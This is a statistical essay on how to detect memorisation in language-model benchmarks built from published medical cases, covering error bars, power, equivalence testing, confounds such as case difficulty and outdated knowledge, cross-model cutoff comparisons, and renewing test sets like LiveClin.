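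The number of cases left for testing depends on the model's training cutoff. Of the 61 usable cases, 30 were published after the cutoffs of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 20 after the reported May 2025 cutoff of Claude Opus 4.5. Lopez and colleagues list September 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-5 without reasoning, which leaves 43 cases, and October 2024 for its reasoning settings, which leaves 39. A three-month buffer after Opus 4.5's cutoff would remove about seven of its 20 cases.

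Even fewer recent cases are available for testing the newest models. At the same rate, NEJM would have published about 16 cases between Claude Opus 5.5's training cutoff in June 2026 and the end of November, and a team as selective as Lopez and colleagues could use about 12 of them.

### The uncertainty of a single score

A score on 56 cases is an estimate of how the model would do on a much larger supply of similar cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error, which measures how much such an estimate varies by chance. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* cases correctly, then

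standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a score of 80% on 56 cases, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 56), or 5.3 percentage points, so the margin is about 10 points either way. Because the number of cases is under the square root, halving that margin takes four times as many cases, which is 224 cases or six years of the NEJM series.

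The formula is unreliable for small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests in which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when a model answers every question correctly. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that the model's true accuracy is exactly 100%.

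Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* equal to 1.96. This moves the centre of the interval towards 50%, and the shift is larger for smaller sets. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

Llama 3.1 scored 16 out of 22 on the newer cases in Buckley and colleagues' study, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 52% to 87% for its true accuracy on new cases. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 47 of the 56 hidden cases in SDBench, which gives an interval of 72% to 91%.

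These intervals account only for chance in which patients were in the set. Grading adds some uncertainty too. Nori and colleagues had physicians check a language model's grading of 112 SDBench diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from human doctors. The physicians disagreed with the model about whether five of the diagnoses were correct, and for four of those they thought its grading was too strict. On a set of 56 cases, changing one grade moves the score by 1.8 percentage points.

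### The uncertainty of a before-after gap

A before-after gap is less certain than either of the two scores behind it, because both vary by chance. If *p*₁ is the accuracy on *n*₁ older cases and *p*₂ the accuracy on *n*₂ newer ones, then

standard error of the gap = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

The smaller group usually accounts for most of the uncertainty in the gap between older and newer cases. For o1-preview, group sizes of 109 older and 34 newer cases can be inferred from Brodeur and colleagues' percentages, and these sizes also reproduce their p-value. With those sizes, the standard error of the gap is 8.5 points, and about 80% of the variance comes from the newer cases.

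The model's 6.3-point drop on the newer cases therefore has a 95% interval from a 23-point drop to a 10-point rise. A method based on Wilson intervals, which suits small groups better, gives a 24-point drop to an 8-point rise. For Llama 3.1, which did 3 points better on the newer cases, the simple formula gives a 19-point drop to a 24-point rise.

These ranges are wide enough to affect the studies' other conclusions. For example, o1-preview outscored GPT-4 by about 16 points on their 70 shared cases, and the interval for o1-preview's before-after gap easily includes a recall effect of that size. The comparison by date therefore cannot rule out that recall produced the whole lead, although it gives no particular reason to think so.

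### Why a non-significant result proves little

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on older cases and 70% on newer ones. The o1-preview comparison, with 109 older and 34 newer cases, would have about a 21% chance of finding a significant difference. Power would be about 15% for the Llama 3.1 comparison, with 70 and 22 cases, and 33% for SDBench, with 248 and 56. Each comparison would therefore most likely show no significant difference even if accuracy really fell by 10 points. The true drop would have to be about 26 points for the o1-preview comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

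Miller gives a formula for choosing the size of a test in advance. Adapted to two separate groups of equal size, it is

*n* per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% requires 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 cases in each group.

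Buckley and colleagues' CPC-Bench draws on more than 7,000 older cases. With that many, the first term in the brackets is close to zero, but the test still needs at least 7.85 × 0.21 / 0.01, or about 165, newer cases. NEJM takes more than four years to publish that many Case Records. If researchers could use only the same share of them as Lopez and colleagues did, they would have to wait more than five and a half years.

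A one-sided test, which looks only for better results on older cases, reduces the numbers to about 230 cases per group and at least 130 newer cases. This is a reasonable choice because recall should help on older cases, but the reduction is small.

A fall of 10 points is also larger than recall would produce in many strong models. Suppose a model would solve 80% of cases without recall, has seen half of the older cases, and can use recall to solve 40% of the seen cases it would otherwise miss. It would score 84% on the older cases and 80% on the newer ones. Detecting that 4-point gap takes about 1,440 cases in each group. Even with unlimited older cases, it takes at least 785 newer ones, and the NEJM series would take 21 years to publish that many.

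### Testing for equivalence

Researchers who want to show that a model's scores are about the same on old and new cases need an equivalence test. They first choose the largest gap they would consider unimportant, for example 5 points. They declare the scores equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% because the test consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each limit. A small study usually fails an equivalence test because its interval is too wide, whereas an ordinary significance test on the same data is likely to find no significant difference.

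For o1-preview, the 90% interval for the before-after gap runs from about −8 to +20 points. The comparison would show equivalence only if a 20-point gap were considered unimportant.

If a model's true accuracy is 80% on both groups, an equivalence test with a 5-point limit needs about 1,100 cases per group for 80% power. With a 10-point limit, it needs about 275. A one-sided test, which only rules out accuracy being higher on older cases by more than the limit, needs about 790 cases per group for the 5-point limit and 200 for the 10-point limit.

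The limit should depend on the claim the test is meant to support. If a model beats physicians by 40 points, a 10-point effect of recall would not change the conclusion, so a fairly loose limit is enough. If it beats another model by 4 points, even a 5-point limit is too loose. Researchers also have to set the limit before they see the results, since otherwise they could choose one that the interval happens to meet.

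### Running each case several times

Some of the uncertainty in a score comes from the model's varying answers to the same case and not from the choice of patients. Miller separates the two. If the researchers run each case *K* times and average the results, then

variance of the score = (variance between cases + average variance within a case / *K*) / *n*

Extra runs reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success on a case is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the variance between cases is 1/12 and the average variance within a case is 1/6. With 30 cases, the margin of error is about 18 points with one run per case, 11 with 20 runs and 10 with unlimited runs. Repeated runs do not help if the model always solves some cases and never solves the others.

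Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times, which gave 1,220 answers per model in each condition. They report in the text that older cases had no significant advantage in any of the 17 configurations they could test. But their supplementary table marks six results as significant, all of them for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its standard setting and given only the vignette, the model listed the right diagnosis in 74.8% of runs on the 31 older cases and 66.0% of runs on the 30 newer ones (adjusted p = 0.008).

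That p-value is close to the result of treating the 1,220 answers as if they came from 1,220 different patients. Miller warns against this because answers to the same question are not independent. With 61 patients, the 8.8-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 15 to 20 points, depending on how much the model's success rate varies between cases, so chance could easily explain the gap.

Sonnet 4.5's largest gap was 17 points, in the runs where the vignette came with a clinician's misleading notes. A gap that size is at the edge of what chance would produce in a single comparison, and the table contains 51. Still, it fits the idea that misleading notes affect a model less when it has memorized the case, so the test would be worth repeating with more patients.

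Asking several questions about each patient creates a similar problem. CPC-Bench has 47,648 questions, but they come from roughly 7,000 cases, and a model that misunderstands a case may get several questions about it wrong. Miller found that the standard errors for a reading test with many questions per passage tripled once the calculation allowed for this grouping.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, to make its answers more consistent. At a temperature of zero, a model may always get a yes-or-no question right if it would otherwise have been right 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it would have been right 40% of the time. This removes the randomness within each case but increases the differences between cases, which more runs cannot reduce.

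### Comparing models on the same cases

Two models tested on the same patients tend to do worse on the same cases. A paired comparison uses the difference between the models' scores on each case, which removes some of the variation caused by case difficulty and gives a more precise result than comparing two separate overall scores.

Testing two models on the same cases can narrow the interval for the difference between them. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with GPT-4 on 70 cases. The models did equally well on 48, o1-preview did better on 17, and GPT-4 did better on 5. These counts seem to reflect the full grading scale. For whether a list included the exact diagnosis or something very close, the reported percentages and p-value fit 14 cases that only o1-preview got right and 3 that only GPT-4 got right. If so, the paired 95% interval for o1-preview's lead is 5 to 27 percentage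 points. Treating the two models' scores as coming from different patients would widen it to 3 to 29 points.

Repeated runs let a paired comparison detect smaller differences between models. In Miller's example, two models answer the same 198 questions, and their chances of success on each question have a correlation of 0.5. With one run per question, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13.2 points, and ten runs reduce the detectable difference to 7.5 points. On the same assumptions, 56 post-cutoff cases could reveal a difference of about 25 points with one run each and 14 points with ten.

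This makes a small post-cutoff set more useful for ranking models than for measuring memorisation. A before-after gap cannot be paired in the same way, because the older and newer cases describe different patients. But researchers can compare the gaps of two models that attempted the same older and newer cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro share a listed cutoff, so Lopez and colleagues split the cases the same way for both. On the vignettes alone, Sonnet 4.5 in its standard setting scored 9 points lower on the newer cases than on the older ones, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 to 7 points higher. If the newer cases had simply been harder, both models should have done worse on them.

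### Pooling studies and using other sources

Researchers can also combine several small comparisons. The gaps for Llama 3.1, o1-preview and MAI-DxO are −3, +6 and −2 points. Weighted by precision, their average is close to zero, with a 95% interval from about −9 to +8 points. That would be fairly good evidence against a large average effect of recall.

But the calculation assumes that the three studies are independent, and they share many patients. The 22 newer cases for Llama 3.1 come from a period that o1-preview's newer cases also cover, and most of SDBench's hidden cases date from the same year. The 112 newer cases in the three studies probably describe fewer than 70 different patients, so the true interval is wider. An average could also obscure the fact that one model memorised a great deal and the other two did not.

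The only way to get hundreds of recent patients quickly is to use more journals. The dermatology set has questions from 893 reports, enough to measure an accuracy of 80% to within about 2.6 points. With MedR-Bench's 1,453 cases, the margin would be about 2 points. Either set has enough recent cases to detect the 4-point gap in the earlier example, if the researchers also prepared a few thousand older cases in the same way.

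But reports from many journals vary in quality, and adding more cases does not correct wrong answers. Suppose that 5% of the published diagnoses are wrong and that a model with a true accuracy of 80% never matches the wrong ones. It would score 76%, an error of 4 points, which is larger than the 2.6-point margin. Wrong diagnoses affect a before-after gap much less. If they are equally common among older and newer cases, a 4-point gap shrinks only to 3.8 points. Large collections of mixed quality are therefore better for detecting memorisation than for measuring accuracy.

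The table shows the margin of error for sets of different sizes and how long NEJM would take to publish that many Case Records at its recent rate. The margins come from the simple formula, so those for the smallest sets are only approximate.

| Cases | Margin if accuracy is 80% | Margin if accuracy is 50% | Time for NEJM to publish them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±18 points | ±22 points | 6 months |
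| 30 | ±14 points | ±18 points | 10 months |
| 56 | ±10 points | ±13 points | 18 months |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±10 points | 2.7 years |
| 165 | ±6 points | ±8 points | 4.4 years |
| 290 | ±5 points | ±6 points | 7.7 years |
| 893 | ±3 points | ±3 points | 24 years |

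## Other reasons why scores differ between older and newer cases

Testing more cases gives a more precise estimate of the gap between scores on older and newer cases, but does not show what caused the gap. Newer cases may be harder or easier than older ones, come from different specialties, or involve diseases and treatments that appeared after the model was trained. Any of these differences can produce a gap even if the model has memorised nothing, or hide a gap that memorisation would otherwise cause.

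In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff, so no model could have memorised the answers. When they split each model's questions at the middle date, four of the five did significantly better on the older half, which evaluators would normally read as a sign of contamination. Their explanation is that a model knows most about the period around its cutoff, and that this knowledge becomes less useful as time passes.

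They also proved that scores and dates alone cannot determine how much memorisation adds to a model's score. Suppose a model diagnoses 80% of older cases correctly. Nobody can observe how it would have done on those cases without having seen them, and its score on newer cases does not show this because those cases involve different patients. Recall could have contributed anything from 0 to 80 points. Testing more cases does not narrow that range unless the evaluator adds an assumption or outside evidence.

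The same limit applies to confidence intervals and equivalence tests. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's success rate on topics from before and after its cutoff and found a difference of 1.6 points (95% interval −5.3 to 8.5). The paper does not treat that interval as a bound on the effect of contamination, because the two groups also differed in the number of papers and possibly in difficulty.

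### Difficulty and the mix of specialties

Nobody adjusts the NEJM cases to keep their difficulty constant, so one year's cases may be harder than another's. The easiest cause to see is a change in the mix of specialties. The model that McDuff and colleagues tested had a top-10 accuracy of 61.6% on internal medicine cases and 45.5% on paediatric ones. If an older set were 10% paediatric and a newer set 30%, with internal medicine making up the rest of both, the model would score 60.0% on the older set and 56.8% on the newer one, a gap of about 3 points without any memorisation. The same change would produce a gap of about 4 points for Google's later Med-Gemini, based on the scores without web search in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024).

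An evaluator can compare scores within each specialty, but each group then has few cases. McDuff and colleagues' collection, for example, has 33 paediatric cases from ten years. If these are spread evenly, only about seven are among the 65 recent cases.

Memorisation can also be hidden if the newer cases are easier. If recall adds 8 points to a model's score on older cases and the newer cases are 8 points easier, the model scores the same on both sets. Nori and colleagues concluded that memorisation did not drive their results on SDBench, because systems tended to do better on the newest cases. But systems would also do better on those cases if recall had raised their scores on the older ones and the newest cases were easier by a larger margin. The physicians' scores can't show whether the newest cases were easier, because the physicians attempted only those 56 cases.

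### New diseases, tests and guidelines

One of the diagnoses in SDBench is Covid-19 pneumonia. A model whose training data ended in early 2019 could not have named it, however well it reasoned. Such cases are probably uncommon in the NEJM series, since doctors have known about most of the diseases in it for decades. A new medical test can cause the same problem when the vignette reports a result the model never learned to interpret.

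Outdated knowledge is a bigger problem for treatment advice, where the right answer can change. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan. In 2024 the European Association of Urology's guideline recommended considering it for some patients with advanced urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder. The 2025 guideline dropped the drug after its US approval for that cancer was withdrawn. A model trained only on the earlier guideline could lose marks on a 2025 case for advice that was correct in 2024.

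This kind of loss may begin well before the training cutoff. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between versions of a guideline, with both the current and the outdated recommendation among the options. Models' accuracy fell gradually as the current guideline became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. The researchers suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in training data because fewer publications have cited them. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) reports a similar pattern for eight models on 512 medical questions whose answers had changed over the years.

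If models score lower on newer cases because their knowledge is outdated, letting them look up current literature should help. When Yan and colleagues allowed lookup on the January 2026 cases in LiveMedBench, Qwen3-14B regained all the points it had lost relative to the full set, but GPT-5.2 regained only 0.3 of 2.4 points. However, their table does not include scores with lookup for the older cases. If lookup would have raised those scores just as much, the improvement does little to explain why the models did worse on the newer cases.

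The team's error analysis also suggests that missing facts played a limited role. In the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each leading model, knowledge gaps explained at most about 8% of failures, while 35% to 48% came from failing to apply medical facts to the particular patient. However, the analysis covered the whole collection, not only the recent cases.

A better test would supply the new information for both older and newer cases. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) uses a suitable design for guidelines, in which the model receives an old recommendation with evidence from the updated guideline, the old recommendation alone, or neither. If such evidence hardly changed scores on older cases but raised scores on newer cases to the same level, outdated knowledge would be the likely cause of the gap.

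### How the cases are written

Changes in wording can also affect scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) analysed results on reworded versions of common benchmarks. Rewording HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, made the questions harder and lowered accuracy by about 21 points even for versions of Llama 2 that served as the uncontaminated baseline.

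A journal could have a similar effect by shortening its case presentations or moving laboratory results from the text into tables. McDuff and colleagues gave their model no tables, so moving results into them would have removed evidence from the vignettes. Their vignettes ranged from 378 to 2,428 words.

Rewriting can also hide memorisation. *Test of Time* (2025) found no systematic drop in accuracy after the training cutoff on questions written by a language model, even though older source material could have been in the training data. Zhang and Stadie suggest that rewriting reduces how much of the remembered information a model can use. Scores on vignettes rewritten by a model, like those in the dermatology set, might therefore show no gap between cases from before and after the cutoff, even if the tested model had memorised some of the original reports.

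### Using clinicians to measure difficulty

One way to check whether newer cases are harder is to give both sets to clinicians who have not read them. If the clinicians' scores fall as much as the model's, difficulty can explain the model's fall. The adjustment is

adjusted change = (model's newer score − model's older score) − (clinicians' newer score − clinicians' older score)

Recall makes this number negative, because it raises the model's score only on older cases.

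In McDuff and colleagues' study, subtracting the change in the unassisted physicians' accuracy from the change in the model's gives a rough adjustment. The model's top-10 accuracy was 3.7 points lower on the recent cases than on the full set, and the physicians' was 1.0 point higher, so the adjusted change is −4.7 points, in the direction that recall would produce. The model's top-1 accuracy was 6.2 points higher on the recent cases and the physicians' was 2.1 points lower, so the adjusted change is +8.3 points, in the opposite direction.

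Excluding the recent cases from the full set makes the adjusted changes about −6.0 and +10.6 points. Each has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, so chance could explain either.

The study involved only 20 physicians, but it assigned each case to one of ten pairs at random, so no pair worked mainly on old or new cases. The result also depends on which physician scores the evaluator uses. When some of the physicians could use search engines and other references, their top-1 accuracy was 4.9 points higher on the recent cases than on the full set. Using that score instead would reduce the adjusted top-1 change from +8.3 to +1.3 points and move the top-10 change from −4.7 to −5.4. However, physicians with a search engine are a poor control because they might find the published case.

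The adjustment also assumes that the same cases are hard for people and models. All 20 physicians were internists, and they ranked the right diagnosis first in 15.5% of internal medicine cases but only 6.1% of paediatric ones. The model did slightly better on the paediatric cases (30.3% against 27.7%). A newer set with more paediatric cases would lower the physicians' top-1 score and slightly raise the model's. After adjustment, the model would appear to have improved relative to case difficulty, when only the mix of specialties had changed. Paediatricians would be a better control for the paediatric cases.

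Clinicians may also remember older cases, and subtracting their scores would then remove part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure. Asking them after each case whether they recognised it would help. Clinicians also keep learning, while a model without search does not. If both sets are equally hard but the newer one requires knowledge of a recent medical test, clinicians who have kept up will do equally well on both, and the adjustment will not remove any of the model's drop in score.

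### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Another model can serve as the control if its training data ended at a different time. Some cases will then be pre-cutoff for one model and post-cutoff for the other, so the evaluator can compare the two models on the same patients. A simple version of this design is

logit P(correct) = ability of the model + ease of the case + δ if the case is pre-cutoff for that model

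The logit of a probability *P* is ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). On the logit scale, the same change in difficulty moves a score of 50% by more percentage points than a score of 90%. The term δ is a model's advantage on cases from before its cutoff.

With only one model, the evaluator cannot separate δ from the ease of the cases. A large δ with equally hard cases would produce the same scores as a δ of zero with harder recent cases. With a second model that has a different cutoff, the two explanations predict different results.

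Suppose an older and a newer model are tested on two sets of cases. The earlier set could have been in both models' training data, but the later set could have been only in the newer model's.

| Model | Earlier set | Later set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 52% | −8 points |
| Newer model | 74% | 70% | −4 points |

The newer model could have seen both sets, so its 4-point fall suggests that the later cases are harder. If they are equally harder for the older model, difficulty accounts for 4 points of its 8-point fall, and the other 4 can still be attributed to exposure. The logit version gives a δ of about 0.13, or roughly 3 points at these levels of accuracy, so the estimate depends a little on whether difficulty has the same effect in percentage points or in logits.

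Zhang and Stadie found evidence that this kind of comparison can work. Using LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems, they compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with models whose cutoffs were in 2025. Relative to those models, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither fell significantly at any other date tested. Harder problems after October 2023 should have affected both models, so a drop at each model's own cutoff is much better evidence of memorisation than an ordinary before-after gap.

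The test used problems from within 160 days of each date. NEJM publishes only about 16 Case Records in that time, so the same test on its cases would detect only a very large effect.

Lopez and colleagues already have the data for a comparison with more cases. They left GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 out of their analysis by date because every case was published after those models' training cutoffs. Comparing the two models' scores on the older and newer cases could show whether the newer ones were harder. If both models' scores fell by about as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which fell 9 points, that would suggest the newer cases were harder, while no fall would make it more likely that Claude had seen the older cases in training.

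That comparison assumes that difficulty affects all the models alike, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are less capable than Sonnet 4.5. Only the weaker model may fail a case that requires a long chain of reasoning, while both may fail a very hard one. In Zhang and Stadie's forecasting tests, five models did better on questions from before a tested date, but none had a significant advantage after an adjustment that used GPT-5 as the control. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimated advantage for their main model, Qwen3.5, rose to 0.055 on their scoring scale, about as large as the false signals from models that could not have memorised the answers. A weak control benefits little from recent knowledge, so its score changes less with the date, and the stronger model's ordinary decline on newer questions looks like the loss of memorised answers.

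Adding more models does not help if the older ones are all weak. Xiao and Cheng compared 69 models on general benchmarks, grouping them by whether they came out before or after the benchmark. Only a handful of old, weak models came out before. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the estimated effect of exposure was +1.72 logits when every question counted equally and −0.78 when more precise estimates counted for more. Xiao and Cheng got a stable estimate, +0.25, only after choosing a benchmark for which the two groups overlapped in ability.

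Even with well-matched models, δ reflects both memory of particular cases and newer medical knowledge. The newer model in the invented example could have been trained on the later case reports, and also on guidelines and research published in the same months. Restricting the comparison to long-known diseases, such as syphilis, would reduce the advantage from newer knowledge.

The number of copies of a case online may also help show whether contamination raised a model's score. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), GPT models solved coding problems more often if the problems appeared frequently on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but only if the problems predated the training cutoff. Difficulty affected success on problems from both before and after the cutoff. Evaluators could look for the same pattern in case reports by counting reprints and summaries. General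 medical knowledge would not obviously help more with widely copied cases, unless those cases also involve better-known diseases.

Developers can separate the two effects more directly. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) compares a model's improvement on texts it was trained on with its improvement on held-out texts over the same period. If a developer withheld a random half of the recent case reports from training, newly learned medicine would help with both halves, and any extra improvement on the half used in training would come from having trained on those reports. This assumes that the model would otherwise have improved equally on both halves, which is reasonable if the split is random.

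### Whether newer medical knowledge counts as competence

There is a good argument for keeping the part of δ that comes from newer knowledge in the newer model's score. Patients have the diseases that are spreading now and need the treatments that are currently recommended, so on this view a model that misses a new disease has made a real mistake. Similarly, a physician who had read nothing since 2023 would be less competent, and nobody would call a colleague's more recent reading an unfair advantage.

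The argument against penalising a model for its training date is that a hospital can give the model current guidelines but cannot easily improve its reasoning. If the test is meant to measure reasoning, the penalty mixes missing knowledge, which lookup may fix, with poor reasoning, which it may not. It also favours whichever model finished training most recently. A reasoning test should therefore use cases that do not depend on recent discoveries, or give every model the same up-to-date references.

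Both views are reasonable because they concern different uses of the score. A hospital that plans to use a model without search should count its outdated knowledge as a weakness, since it will affect patients. A researcher measuring how much memorisation raised the model's score on older cases should not count outdated knowledge, because a model can lack recent knowledge without having memorised any cases.

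## How post-cutoff test sets expire and are renewed

A case published after one model's training cutoff may predate the cutoff of a newer model. By late 2026, every case from 2024 and 2025 predated the leading models' cutoffs.

### Which sets are still post-cutoff

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, eight days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The software directory TrustList lists their training cutoffs as 18 May 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra*) and June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5.2*). Cases from 2024 and 2025 therefore predate both cutoffs.

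Some smaller models have earlier cutoffs. The training data of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 runs to July 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B has a reported cutoff of September 2025. Even for these two, few of the sets described so far contain usable cases:

| Case set | Publication dates | Post-cutoff for Haiku 4.5 | Post-cutoff for Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer NEJM cases used with Llama 3.1 | January to July 2024 | None | None |
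| SDBench hidden cases | 2024 to mid-2025 | None | None |
| LiveClin, public edition | January to June 2025 | None | None |
| LiveClin, private August set | August 2025 | All | None |
| Lopez and colleagues' 61 NEJM cases | January 2024 to January 2026 | About 15 | About 10 |

The last row assumes that the cases are spread evenly over the period. LiveMedBench's forum cases also run to January 2026, so those from the last few months are still usable for both models.

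For each model, Anthropic gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is dependable, and a training data cutoff, which can be months later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists February 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for Haiku 4.5, while *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists July 2025 as the end of the model's training data. An evaluator who used the February date would wrongly treat the LiveClin cases from March to June 2025 as post-cutoff.

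Lopez and colleagues listed January 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its training data runs to July 2025. About half of the 30 cases they counted as published after the cutoff may therefore have been in its training data. If the model memorised any of them, the 9-point gap between its scores on older and newer cases understates the effect of recall.

A post-cutoff test set can expire within months. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with training data up to January, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with data up to June, so cases from February to May 2026 were post-cutoff for the newest Fable model for less than three months. Some releases change the cutoff little or not at all. Fable 5.2 kept the June cutoff, and GPT-6.2 Astra's cutoff is 18 days later than the one given in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

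### A benchmark with no post-cutoff cases

Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, tested four models in August 2025 on 67 case studies of patients with hearing problems. The cases came from textbooks and casebooks published between 2020 and 2023, before every model's training cutoff, so the team had no newer cases for comparison. The team also did not run a completion probe or a membership inference test, and acknowledges that recall may have raised the scores.

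Each model received the patient's history as text and the test results as images, such as audiograms, which chart the quietest sounds a patient can hear at each pitch. It had to interpret the results, give a diagnosis and recommend what to do next. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models averaged 67.9 for interpretation, 67.8 for diagnosis and 89.7 for recommendations. Claude Opus 4.5, which graded the answers, found critical errors, such as misjudging the severity of a hearing loss by at least two grades, in 35.4% of the interpretations.

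Li and colleagues argue that memorisation does not explain this pattern, because familiarity with the cases should have improved the interpretations. All four models also failed the interpretation task on the same 11 cases, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. This is good evidence that the models read audiograms badly, but the high score for recommendations could still be partly due to recall. A textbook gives its advice in words, whereas the exact hearing thresholds may appear only in a chart. A model that remembered the text could give good advice and still misread the audiogram.

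The team also gave 16 of the cases to two audiologists, who made one critical error in 32 interpretations, compared with 52 in 64 for the models. The team offers this as further evidence against memorisation, but it had deliberately picked cases that the models tended to fail, which would exclude most of the cases the models had memorised.

### How LiveClin renews its cases

A textbook collection like this one can only get older. *LiveClin*, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the company Ant Group, instead replaces its entire test set every January and July.

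The first edition uses case reports published in PubMed Central's open-access collection in the first half of 2025. GPT-4.1 sorted them into 72 disease groups, and the team sampled up to 30 reports from each group, 2,150 in all. OpenAI's o3 turned each report into a short scenario with three to six multiple-choice questions, each with ten options. A second copy of o3 reviewed the questions, and the first revised them until the second rated all of them accurate and more than 60% of them demanding. The team dropped any case that did not meet this standard within ten rounds.

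Another copy of o3 then checked each question against the report and checked that someone who had not read the report could work out the answer. Finally, 239 physicians reviewed the cases, and a senior physician inspected each first reviewer's work. Of the 2,150 cases, 1,822 passed every check. The team kept 1,407 of these, which had 6,605 questions, to balance the disease groups.

One case follows a 30-year-old woman with a painful knee. The model first interprets an X-ray, then chooses the next test, reads the biopsy and selects chemotherapy for a bone cancer. The next part is set 20 months after her first visit, when the cancer is in her spine. For the last question, the model must decide how to treat her once the cancer has also spread to her lungs. The model can see its earlier answers throughout.

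The main score, case accuracy, counts a case as solved only if the model answers all of its questions correctly. A model that gets 80% of questions right, with its errors spread at random, would solve only about 35% of the cases.

The team tested 26 models. The best was o3 at 35.7%, followed by GPT-5 at 35.5%, the open model InternVL-3.5-241B at 34.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 33.7%. GPT-4o scored 14.7%, and MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, scored lowest at 7.5%. The margin of error is about 2.5 points for scores near the top, so the order of the first four is uncertain. o3 may also have an advantage because it wrote and screened the questions. On a sample of 100 cases, only GPT-5 and o3 beat the attending physicians, and only slightly, while the most senior physicians did better than any model.

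The argument for renewal rests partly on a pilot study of 200 cases from each half-year between early 2023 and early 2025, none of them checked by physicians. GPT-5 scored 45.0% in its best period before its training cutoff and nearly 10 points less on cases from after it. The team attributes the drop to both contamination and outdated knowledge. But with 200 cases per period, the margin of error for such a gap is about 10 points, and comparing the newer cases with the best earlier period exaggerates the drop.

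Each new edition takes an estimated 11 days and $53,500. Of that money, $45,000 goes to physicians' reviews, $5,000 to running the models and $3,500 to writing the questions.

Two editions a year may still be too few. The LiveClin team relies on a lag of six to eight months between collecting a model's training data and releasing the model. If a model comes out in mid-April after a six-month lag, its data ends in mid-October. The January edition covers July to December, so more than half of its cases would predate the model's cutoff.

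Fable 5.1 had a lag of at most three months. On LiveClin's schedule, the July 2026 edition would cover cases from January to June 2026. All of them would have been published before the training cutoffs of Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and only those from the last six weeks of that period would have been published after GPT-6.2 Astra's cutoff.

### LiveClin's private sets and its check on rare diseases

LiveClin also has a private leaderboard, updated monthly, to catch developers who tune their models to the public questions. A model tuned this way should score higher on the public edition than on the private one. The first two private sets have 140 items each, from reports published in July and August 2025. GPT-5 scored 35.5% on the public edition, 36.8% on the July set and 34.1% on the August set. The nine models compared stayed in the same order, and the team concluded that its safeguards work.

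These models probably finished training before the questions became public, so the comparison is more useful as a baseline for later models than as a test of the safeguards. The score changes are also oddly uniform. Relative to the public edition, every model gained 1.3 or 1.4 points in July and lost between 1.2 and 1.4 in August. Scores on sets of 140 questions should vary more, since chance alone can move a score near 35% by about 8 points. Most of the percentages also do not match a whole number of correct answers (36.8% of 140 is 51.5). The team may have weighted or averaged the results, but the reported scores are weak evidence of stability.

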